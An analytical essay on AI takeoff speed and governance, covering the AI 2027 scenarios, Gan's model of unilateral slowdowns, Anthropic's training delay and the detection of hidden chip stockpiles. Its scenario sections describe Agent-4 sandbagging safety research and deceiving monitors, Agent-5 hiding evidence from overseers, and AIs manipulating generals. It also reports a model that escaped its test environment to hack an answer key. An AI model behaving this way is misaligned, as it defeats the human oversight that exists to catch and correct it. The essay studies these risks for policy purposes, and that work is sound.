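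People who expect an intelligence explosion reply that good researchers need fewer experiments, because they choose better ones, try ideas on small models first and stop hopeless runs early. *AI 2027* already allows for a severe bottleneck. In its scenario, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 15 million researchers thinking at human speed in September 2027, but they speed up algorithmic progress only 50-fold. The dispute is whether a realistic bottleneck would be even tighter.

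Data from the AI industry fit both views. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well labour can replace compute. In their basic model, labour replaced compute fairly easily. When they accounted for companies needing to experiment on larger and larger models, labour no longer replaced compute easily, and research needed both. The data cover only four companies and no period in which AI did most of the research, so they can't show which model is right.

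How much automated research shortens the time to react depends heavily on whether small experiments are informative. If an idea works only in very large models, even a clever researcher has to test it on one. A reader in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, but cited no data.

Measurements of how much AI helps researchers today are also hard to interpret. In 2025, METR, a group that tests AI systems, ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced open-source programmers. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools of early 2025 are out of date, but the programmers' misjudgment gives reason to be cautious about surveys. In early 2026, 16 technical staff at Anthropic estimated how much the company's Claude Opus 4.6 model had raised their productivity.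 Their answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

If that median was right, AI had doubled each researcher's labour but not the pace of research. In the equation, doubling L raises the growth rate by 32% if a is 0.4 and by 62% if a is 0.7. This multiplier of 1.3 to 1.6 is close to the 1.5 that *AI 2027* gives for the same period. Anthropic has since released much stronger models, so the figure is probably higher now. But it rests on the impressions of 16 people, and it would have been much the same whether or not an explosion was coming.

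Other evidence from 2026 shows AI taking over coding quickly. Early in the year, the AI Futures Project wrote that progress over the previous three to five months had been faster than it expected. It cited METR's measure of the length of programming tasks that AI can complete, and Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, which was earning over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. By July, AI had become too capable for METR's tests to measure, and METR had largely stopped publishing scores, as Kokotajlo explained in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. This is good evidence that L is rising, but it is only weak evidence about a.

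According to Kokotajlo, the most plausible remaining obstacle is that AI needs far more examples than a person does to learn a new skill. He thinks this matters less in AI research, because a company can set hundreds of thousands of agents to work on research projects and see which ones produce better models. That would supply plenty of examples, but producing them takes experiments, which are limited by the same shortage of chips.

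### Months or years?

In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives nine months after automated coding. The scenario bases this timing on estimates of how long people alone would need for each stage, shortened to allow for help from AI. *AI 2027* estimates that the progress it describes for 2027, from AI that can mostly do an engineer's job to AI that surpasses everyone at everything, could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

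In July 2025 they pushed back their median forecast for automated coding by a year and a half. A year later, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. Astral Codex Ten puts the jump from a basically normal world to superintelligence at "a year or two".

Those durations matter because inspections need technology for monitoring what happens inside data centres, which would take one to two years to get ready, according to Astral Codex Ten. If governments started work on it the day AI automated coding, a nine-month intelligence explosion would finish before the technology was ready. If the explosion took two years, the technology might be ready just in time, but only if nobody argued about the terms. In a fast takeoff, governments would therefore have to build the monitoring equipment before they had proof that they needed it.

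### Three races in which diplomacy comes too late

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the US and China have three chances for diplomacy. The first comes in August 2027, when China sounds out American diplomats about arms control. The talks produce no agreement because US officials would rather increase their lead. They have already asked the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres, while hawks in Beijing want action against Taiwan, which makes most of America's AI chips. Both governments are preparing for the worst from each other, and it is hard to tell whether such preparations are for defence or attack.

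In October, a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's newest AI, Agent-4, may be working against the company. The evidence is circumstantial. Agent-4 does some safety research better when researchers add random noise to its workings, as if it had been using part of its ability to do the work badly. Monitoring tools also pick up signs of deception, but they have raised false alarms before. These signs are much less clear than those in a real case from 2026 that Kokotajlo discusses, in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company to look for an answer key.

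DeepCent is two months behind, and a full investigation could use up the whole lead. A committee of company executives and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain retrains it a little, which removes the warning signs but leaves the fault. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that making superintelligence safe would probably take more than a year, partly because a capable AI can hide its failures until it is too late. If so, safety checks can fail even at a company that is not especially reckless, because doing the work properly would take longer than its two-month lead.

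Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 learns what evidence would make the committee stop and keeps it from appearing. China, now three months behind and frightened by its own safety researchers' findings, offers "unprecedented concessions" for a treaty to pause development. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why America should stop when it is winning, and he agrees.

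As China's position gets worse, it offers better terms, but Washington becomes less interested in a deal. A treaty would have been easier to reach when neither side knew who was ahead, or when the lead was too small to matter much. By November the Americans also depend on Agent-5 for much of their information, so new evidence is unlikely to change their minds.

In 2028, AI systems in both countries persuade the generals that the other side is building terrifying weapons. Each side arms in response, which makes the warnings look true. In 2029, the two countries agree to replace their AIs with a jointly designed system, Consensus-1, under international monitoring, but the old AIs have designed it to serve themselves. The monitors can confirm that every chip runs the new system but cannot tell what goals it will pursue. In 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

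The last part of the story depends on an AI that is hostile, extremely persuasive and able to hide both facts from experts, and sceptics can reasonably doubt all of that. The two refusals in 2027 require only that the leader values its lead and that the follower has nothing to offer that is worth more. They don't depend on such an AI, and in August Agent-4 does not yet exist.

The story also simplifies matters by giving America a single dominant company. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two American rivals only one month behind. To slow the country down, the government would then have to restrain all three companies, and a Chinese negotiator would want proof that it had.

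Plan D in *AI 2040* leads to a race by a different route. The D stands for "default" or "do nothing", and thezvi judges in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the world is still mostly on this path. Companies automate their research as fast as they can, let AI run their data centres, and work with the government on weapons and robot factories. In the AI Futures Project's written version, negotiations fail because the United States will not let China check whether it is complying, and China refuses a deal that it can't check.

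Inspectors who can confirm that a data centre is not training a forbidden model may also learn how its owner trains permitted ones, so the side that is ahead risks revealing its methods if it lets them in. If it keeps them out, it cannot prove that it has slowed down, even when it has, and its rival has to plan as though it has not. One of the scenario's writers said in the online discussion that the shorter scenarios, unlike Plan A, have no definite ending. Plan D is therefore more useful as an account of how talks could fail than as a forecast of how the race would end.

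The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that favours a worldwide halt, describes a race run by the state. In the "US National Project" of its *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Washington races to build advanced AI and to take sole control of its development worldwide. To succeed, it must do seven things:

- stay ahead of other countries
- keep the technology from terrorists
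- avoid war
- overcome any limits in hardware or software
- avoid building an AI that escapes control
- turn its lead into a decisive advantage
- prevent a seizure of power at home

MIRI puts no probabilities on these. If each independently had a 90% chance of success, the whole project would have a 48% chance. MIRI rates the project's risk of misuse as low, because a central project can guard its models closely, but rates the risks of war, loss of control and lasting authoritarian rule as high. MIRI has a firm view on the subject, and it based these ratings on judgement rather than a model.

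Late diplomacy is so difficult in this case because the project's aim gives a rival the motive Katzke and Futerman describe for an early attack. A faster takeoff also leaves the rival less time to find out whether its fear is justified. An American promise to stop short of total control would not help much, because the rival could not enforce it afterwards. Washington may not know how long it can safely negotiate, since MIRI lists measuring the American lead among unsolved research problems.

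### If takeoff takes years

A takeoff of five years would remove some of these difficulties. A three-month safety test would take up a twentieth of that time, rather than a third of a nine-month takeoff. Governments would have time to build monitoring equipment and find its faults, and leaders would have time to discover that they had misjudged a rival and respond. If AI tripled the pace of research, a two-month lead would equal six months of human-paced research, a gap that a follower could hope to close by copying.

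The reason for the slower pace also matters. If scarce compute holds research back, the country with more chips keeps its lead, and the weaker one may still fear a slow defeat. But an agreement to limit chips would then restrain the main factor that decides the race. If progress slows because good ideas run out instead, the leader stalls first and the follower catches up, so both winning the race and cheating on an agreement bring less benefit.

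A slow takeoff would do little by itself to reduce the reluctance of governments that don't expect superintelligence at all. Thezvi quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who sees an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful and people, like himself, who don't. But if takeoff lasted five years, the doubters could watch AI take over research and change their minds with several years left to negotiate. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the White House grasps what is happening in August and faces superintelligence by December.

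## When one country or company slows down alone

A government that takes the danger seriously and is ahead of its rival can slow its own AI development and use some of its lead to make the technology safer. A leading company can do the same within its industry. Such a unilateral slowdown needs no treaty or inspectors, but it can last only as long as the lead does, and leads in AI are short. How much time the leader has depends on how fast the follower can move once the leader stops producing new ideas to copy.

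### A leader with a safety budget

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has put numbers on this problem. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, begins with one leading developer. The takeoff starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In between, capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 at a monthly rate of

φ(F) × (xK)^ε

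- K is the developer's compute, which doubles every six months.
- x is the share of compute it spends on capability research. The rest goes to customers and to safety research.
- φ(F) is how productive research is with models of capability F. It grows tenfold over the takeoff, because better models help more with the research.
- ε is 0.5, so a developer needs four times the research compute to double its pace.

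At full speed, the developer puts half its compute into capability research and 5% into safety, and the takeoff lasts 18 months. The first half of the capability scale takes about 15 of those months and the second half about three.

Meanwhile, the developer builds up safety knowledge, S. The hazard, meaning the monthly chance of a catastrophe if none has happened yet, is

[h(F) + k(F) × the rate at which F is rising] × e^(−S)

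The first term is the danger from keeping a model of a given capability in use, which adds up month by month. The second is the danger from training a stronger model whose properties are still unknown. Safety knowledge reduces both. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the hazard at every later level to about 36% of what it would have been. Extra spending has diminishing returns, so a developer that quadruples its safety budget learns only 1.5 times as fast.

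In this model, a delay lets the developer learn more before it builds its most dangerous systems, but the developer also spends longer exposed to the hazard from each system it has. The timing of the delay matters a lot, because three quarters of the hazard in a full-speed takeoff falls in the last three months.

### Why catching up takes longer than the lag

Gan then adds a follower that never slows down. Its capability, F_B, rises at a monthly rate of

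a_B × e^(γt) × φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ × (F − F_B)

The first part is the follower's own research, which speeds up as its compute grows and its models improve. The rate γ is half the growth rate of compute, because extra compute brings diminishing returns. The second part is diffusion, in which the follower learns from the leader and closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap each month, until it catches up and has nothing left to learn from the leader.

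Suppose the leader stops when the follower is six months behind and has been keeping pace. In a simplified case where the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the follower initially closes a sixth of the gap each month. About 80% of this comes from diffusion, which closes 13.2% of the remaining gap a month, and the rest comes from its own research, which closes 3.4% of the original gap a month. At its initial speed, the follower would catch up in six months. But there is less to copy as the gap narrows, so after six months 31% of the gap remains and the follower is moving at less than half its original speed. It needs another six months to catch up.

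In general, the catch-up time is ln(1 + u)/δ, where u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. This is (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u times the raw lead, or about twice the raw lead when u is 3.9, as in the example. When the follower does all its own research, the catch-up time equals the raw lead.

In the full model, where the follower's research accelerates, Gan calculates that δ is 10.6% a month and that diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. Nobody measured that share. Gan took a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and worked out how much diffusion would make both true. Most of the other important inputs are also judgements:

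| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a full-speed takeoff | 18 months | AI Futures Project's judgement |
| Chance that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project's judgement |
| The same chance under strict safety regulation | 40% | AI Futures Project's judgement, used to set how fast safety knowledge grows |
| Follower's lag and catch-up time | 6 and 12 months | AI Futures Project's judgement |
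| Doubling time of compute | 6 months | Gan's assumption |
| Effect of extra compute on research (ε) | 0.5 | Gan's assumption |
| Follower's rate of safety learning | Half the leader's | Gan's assumption |
| Diffusion's share of the follower's progress | 81% | Calculated from the other inputs |

The AI Futures Project put the lag at four to eight months. If the catch-up time stayed at 12 months, the simplified version would have diffusion supplying 94% of the follower's progress with a four-month lag and 58% with an eight-month lag. The catch-up time would be shorter if Chinese developers did most of their own work. If diffusion supplied 41% of the follower's progress and the lag were still six months, the follower would catch up in 7.6 months instead of 12.

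### When the leader loses its lead

A leader that slows without stopping falls behind only if it advances more slowly than the follower can through its own research. In Gan's calibration, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's full speed when the two have equal models. Because research compute has weak returns, the leader could cut its research share from 50% to about 0.86% and still never fall behind. If the leader cut the share to 0.5%, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months.

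Such a deep cut is still reckless because it uses up the lead that would give the leader time to deal with surprises. At the smallest share that keeps the leader in front to the end, the leader finishes after 47 months, just as the follower draws level. That leaves no time to deal with a problem such as a fault that takes three months to fix.

A complete pause of 12 months also uses up the whole lead, but it can greatly reduce the danger if the leader spends the year on safety work. If both countries race, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere is 80%. If the leader pauses for a year and moves its research compute into safety work, the chance falls to 29%. If it stops safety research too and sells the compute to customers, the chance falls only to 71%.

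The 29% also depends on the large assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from both, for example by stopping the other's project. If the follower completes its own takeoff, the leader's pause reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 99% to 94%. A country that slows down alone may therefore still need to win decisively afterwards, which may be very hard, as Fearon argued about nuclear powers.

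The leader has good reason to try a less violent option, publishing its safety research while guarding the research that makes models more capable. If the follower finishes its takeoff but adopts half of the leader's safety discoveries, a year's pause leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe instead of 94%. Halving the spread of capability research adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months. Gan did not model what either measure would cost. Much research is also useful for both safety and capability, so developers may struggle to share one without the other.

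### Safety rules that backfire

A government could also slow its companies with a standing rule. Gan tested several such rules while the follower raced. The table assumes that the first arrival ends the danger from both countries. Parts may not add up to the total because of rounding.

| What the leader does | Chance of catastrophe | From the leader's AI | From the follower's AI |
|---|---|---|---|
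| Races | 80% | 67% | 13% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% |
| Spends 5% of compute on capability research and 25% on safety throughout | 41% | 11% | 31% |
| Raises safety spending to 25% at customers' expense | 57% | 41% | 16% |
| Slows whenever the monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% |
| Uses only models from some months earlier for research | 87% | 51% | 36% |

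With no rival in the model, the risk ceiling lowers the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the rule about older models lowers it to 68%. Both rules slow the leader most when its AI is most capable and the hazard is highest. With a rival, that slowdown lets the follower catch up, though it has learned about safety at only half the leader's rate. The world then spends extra months with two very dangerous projects, and the regulator has no authority over the second.

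Fixed limits on research compute do better partly because they spread the delay over the whole takeoff. In the version shown, the developer also devotes five times the normal share to safety, which explains much of the advantage.

This result is a reason for caution about rules that cover only one country, but it is fragile. Racing looks better than a risk ceiling largely because the leader finishes sooner and, by assumption, ends the follower's project. If the follower finishes its project anyway, racing and the ceiling both give 99%, and the rule about older models gives 97%, slightly better than racing. These figures therefore support an argument against domestic safety rules only if the winner could shut down its rival.

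### Spending the lead in *AI 2027*

Plan C in *AI 2040* is a unilateral slowdown. Thezvi gives its full name as "Burn the Lead" and describes it as roughly the *AI 2027* scenario with a bit more awareness. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* shows in some detail how a leader in the AI race might use the time.

The slowdown ending of AI 2027 branches off in October 2027, when the committee overseeing OpenBrain has evidence that Agent-4 may be working against the company. In this ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain first locks the shared memory through which half a million copies of Agent-4 communicate, so they have to write to one another in English. Weaker AIs read the messages and look for lies. The company also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which multiplies its expertise by five. They isolate copies of Agent-4 saved in different weeks and ask each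 the same questions about its research. Because the copies can't coordinate their answers, they contradict one another, which gives OpenBrain enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down.

OpenBrain then restarts older models and trains a new one, Safer-1, which has to reason in plain English. The company does not train it to make its reasoning look nice, so people can generally see what it is thinking. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but researchers would quickly notice if it plotted against them. But it multiplies the pace of research by only 20, while Agent-4 could multiply it by 70.

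AIs do most of the thinking and all of the coding in this programme, according to the passage reproduced in *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending*. Hundreds of top human researchers would need many years to do the same work without AIs, so the plan can be finished within a short lead only if people can get honest safety research out of AIs they do not trust.

By November, OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent is shrinking, because OpenBrain spent October building a model less capable than its September one while DeepCent kept going. The president responds by using emergency powers to shut down the projects of the five trailing American companies and have them sell most of their compute. This speeds up OpenBrain's safety work but does not slow China.

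The ending is good in that people stay in control, but a small group of them ends up with enormous power. The scenario's writers say they do not recommend it, and that they started from the crisis and looked for the most plausible way out. Thezvi compares it to a Hail Mary pass, the long, desperate throw at the end of an American football game.

Plan C's weak point is its schedule. DeepCent is two months behind. By Gan's formula, OpenBrain's lead would last about four months if DeepCent got 80% of its progress through diffusion, and only two if DeepCent did all its own research. If the safety work took a year, OpenBrain would lose its lead before finishing. It could then resume racing with a system it did not trust, or let DeepCent take the lead and hope that DeepCent's AI was safe. The government could attack the Chinese project or ask for a treaty, but the committee's sceptics have already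 called both options extreme and unlikely. A failed Plan C can therefore turn into Plan B or Plan D, with less time left.

### Anthropic's six weeks

In the autumn of 2026, a leading company tried slowing down alone on a very small scale. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers should increase their models' capabilities more slowly, for two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also thought that a swarm of agents as badly aligned as the OpenAI agents that had hacked another company, but more capable, could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

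Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step. Amodei believed even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment.

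On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had also delayed a training run, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company had put off its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted this, in a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. The company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January, according to Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*.

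Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A day later, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gave the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

That estimate comes from the group's computer model of AI progress, which forecasts when AI will reach particular levels of ability. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say their favourite way to tie the model to data is to estimate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies, and extend that trend until a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. Forecasters can then add a policy to the model and see how far the dates move.

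The dates barely move in this case because Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its research. Its staff can keep testing ideas with the models they already have, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they find. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. The model also relies on a forecast of very rapid progress. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecasts for the full automation of AI research to 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026), after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate.

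Amodei and Lifland can both be right because they are measuring different things. A six-week delay gives up about half of a three-month lead over a competitor, which is a commercial sacrifice, but it barely changes when dangerous AI arrives. Neither measure includes the security work, which may be the most valuable part. A rival that stole the weights would close the gap at once, and Gan's model doesn't include that possibility.

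Some readers doubted that Anthropic had given up even that much. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining a model and was now using its chips for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that if such a public pause were fake, someone would probably blow the whistle. Embedded evaluators could check this better than either commenter.

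### Waiting before using a new model

Anthropic's second commitment, which may matter more, is to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation that would impose such a waiting period on all American companies, and suggests starting with 60 to 90 days.

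| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60–90 days) | About 3.5–5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

The last column is from Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. Like Lifland, they used the AI Futures Project's model, so the agreement between their results is not an independent check. A waiting period causes more delay than a late training run because it applies to every new model, each time keeping the best one out of research. The delay is still short because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra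 year or two he hoped for.

The mathematician Olle Häggström was harsher. Amodei's first essay had reminded him of a driver who slows from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the second essay, he revised the driver's reduced speed to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

A waiting period that binds only American companies also resembles Gan's rule about older models, which raised the global risk when the follower raced. The lags may differ in length, and Gan's result depends on the assumption that the winner can stop its rival. But a longer American waiting period would not necessarily make the world safer if China doesn't adopt one.

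### Going first

Amodei's main argument for acting alone is that it sets an example. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". He notes that a White House accord has recommended steps like embedded evaluators for the whole industry, though Anthropic's example may not have been the cause. Setting an example probably has less effect across borders, because Chinese developers compete much less for the same staff.

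Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the thezvi blog, objects to how Anthropic gains this influence. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can lead on safety, and that this encourages others in both races. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field, and that a company in second place can still set an example, though a less powerful one.

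A slowdown can also produce evidence about alignment. Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because models then were too weak to reveal much about it. Current models can deceive and can attack computer systems, so researchers have something relevant to study. Even a short pause gives a company practice at slowing down and gives evaluators practice at confirming that it did, a skill treaty inspectors would need.

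In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) writes that AI may greatly accelerate its own development in 2027, and that the federal government is unlikely to act before then unless there is a much worse incident. He therefore wants campaigners to press AI companies or the state of California for a pause or a severe slowdown within 6 to 12 months.

The case against slowing down alone is clearest for a single company. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post imagined a developer that sees an 80% chance of a good outcome if it goes quickly, and a 60% chance if a competitor does. By the developer's own estimate, stopping while the competitor carries on makes a good outcome less likely. But if stopping might persuade everyone to slow down, and that would raise the chance to 95%, then stopping is the better bet as long as the developer thinks it at least 57% likely to work. The argument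 for carrying on also fails as a general rule, because every company can believe that it is the careful one, and then none of them stops.

The disagreement about whether a country can slow down alone is mostly about how long safety work will take. Mowshowitz reports, with approval, Amodei's view that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. Amodei still rejects a full stop because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. If a few months are enough, Plan C could work. If Amodei's figure of a year or two is right, the leader would need all of Gan's 12 months and probably more. If Lifland is right, the leader would need an agreement with China.

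Lifland nevertheless wants AI research paused as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious. A pause would show this more convincingly than a speech if America had to give something up to do it. The objection is that America would be giving up what it could offer in a deal. If China expects America to pause anyway, it has little reason to accept inspections in return, and it may prefer to use the time to catch up.

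Lifland would make the pause conditional. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, America would resume development, as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. The threat to resume weakens as talks go on. In the simplified version of Gan's example, a leader that pauses for six months to negotiate still has six months before the follower catches up, but it has already lost more than two thirds of its capability lead.

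## Secret stockpiles of chips and covert projects

A country that leads in AI no longer has to rely on its lead once it reaches an agreement, but it has to know that its rival has really stopped. A government could sign, open its declared data centres to inspectors, and keep other chips for a covert AI project. The AI Futures Project thinks such a project would need more than ten years to succeed, and that somebody would probably discover it first. The ten-year estimate depends on the project having few chips and getting little useful research from outside.

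### From undeclared chips to a working project

Most of the chips in a covert project would date from before the deal, because new ones would be much easier to control. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that goes with them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and governments could halt production at any factory where inspectors lost track of chips.

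Existing chips are harder to account for than new ones. Each party would declare the chips it had when it joined, and the other would have to check that the list was complete. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if new chips are tracked successfully, the search for undeclared chips has to succeed only once, because a hidden stockpile can't grow afterwards. They also compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that these focus more on monitoring declared sites than on finding undeclared ones.

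To start training, a cheating government would also need a site with enough power and cooling, and staff who kept quiet. The AI Futures Project assumes a stockpile of about 500,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilization, those chips would take about two months to complete a training run of 10^27 operations, about 19 months for 10^28, and about 16 years for 10^29. Nobody knows which of these is closest to what dangerous AI would require, and the covert project would need the same chips for its experiments.

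### How big is the stockpile?

In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and about half of them are used for AI research. The hidden stockpile of 500,000 is only 0.25% of the total, or 0.5% of the research half, but it is still a lot of hardware. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips, estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, shipping 500,000 would take a little over three weeks.

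Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. It also describes the worst case as China hiding 1.5% of its own compute. This would be consistent with the assumed stockpile of 500,000 chips if China had about 33 million in total, a sixth of the world's chips. If the 1.5% were instead a share of the world's chips, it would be 3 million, six times the assumed stockpile.

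In a third comparison, one of the scenario's writers said that a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. This implies that a leading laboratory had about 15 million H100-equivalents, or 15% of all research compute, which is believable for one company among several.

| Comparison | H100-equivalents | Times the size of the stockpile |
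|---|---|---|
| All AI chips at the start of 2029 | 200 million | 400 |
| Chips used for AI research | 100 million | 200 |
| One leading laboratory before the deal (implied) | 15 million | 30 |
| 1.5% of the world's chips | 3 million | 6 |

Comparing the stockpile with a single laboratory is the most useful way to judge its danger, because one laboratory might have been enough to start an intelligence explosion. The stockpile would also matter more under a total halt, when no legal project would be moving ahead of it.

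### Why the project would take more than a decade

A reader of the scenario worked out that its covert project would probably match top human experts in about 2043 and reach superintelligence in about 2044. The reader asked why the project would need more than ten years to do what a racing company would have done in one. The AI Futures Project replied that compute is a key driver of progress and the covert project has very little.

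The simple research equation, with exponents a for labour and b for experimental compute, gives a rough idea of how much having fewer chips slows a project. If AIs do the research, a project with a thirtieth of the chips has about a thirtieth of both the labour and the experimental compute, so it works 30^(a + b) times more slowly. A year's work takes 15 years if a and b are both 0.4, and five and a half years if both are 0.25. It takes more than ten years only if the exponents add up to at least 0.68, which is possible but far from established.

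Chips also wear out. One participant in the online discussion thought that most break after about five years of use, though this was only an impression. If so, a project that couldn't get replacements would lose most of its compute in that time. This is a good reason for inspectors to keep watching the factories long after the first search.

### What leaked methods and models would change

None of this accounts for what the covert project could learn from others. Under Plan A it could learn a great deal, because the plan requires companies to publish their algorithms, and the project could read them too. The requirement is meant to let outsiders check the algorithms' safety and to keep any company from hoarding a breakthrough.

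How quickly a covert project could make up for a shortage of chips depends on how fast published methods improve. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) uses an estimate that algorithms would become 50% more efficient each year under a strict treaty, compared with a threefold gain each year at today's pace. If every improvement reached the covert project and worked on its hardware, the project would make up for a thirtyfold shortage of chips in 8.4 years at the slower rate and 3.1 years at the faster one. It would then be about where a leading laboratory was when the deal began, still short of superintelligence.

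Plan A tries to reduce this problem by steering companies towards progress that is hard to transfer to covert projects, such as methods that work only on very large models or depend on huge libraries of training exercises. The plan also relies on adding compute to legal projects rather than finding better algorithms. According to a participant in the discussion, one of its writers conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress has to come from regulation, because transparency alone won't slow it enough.

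Finished models would help a covert project even more directly. If it had the weights of an expert-level AI, it could skip years of training and use its chips to run copies of that AI as researchers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that Plan A would therefore ban training new open-weight models (which anyone can download) after 2030. The plan would also make data centres' outside connections so slow that copying the weights over the network would take decades.

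Models released before the ban would remain available, though. In that article, Astral Codex Ten expected open models to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos within 6 to 12 months if trends held. The US government had temporarily banned Fable because it feared hacking and terrorism, and Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public. A covert project would start with the models that were public in 2030, which might be considerably better than Fable and Mythos.

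In the worst case, someone publishes a method for building superintelligence with only 500,000 chips. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that either government could then secretly break the deal. The agreement would survive only if each government were too afraid of its own AI to use the method.

### How inspectors would look for hidden chips

Inspectors would begin by comparing chipmakers' sales records with what each country declares. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, using public sources, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming a company. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners, so between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner.

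Identifying who owns the chips also doesn't show where they are. Epoch AI had located the buildings that hold only 15% of the chips, though it was looking for the largest sites, not all of them. Governments with access to private sales records should do much better. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarize, Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that their owners could declare. That makes 98.5% a reasonable target, but the best public effort so far has traced 78%, and only to an owner.

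Satellite images can reveal buildings that appear in no records. AI chips produce so much heat that their cooling equipment usually stands outside or on the roof. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and their fans to estimate a site's power use, and from that its compute, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that public lists of data centres vary in accuracy and that images provide an independent check on them.

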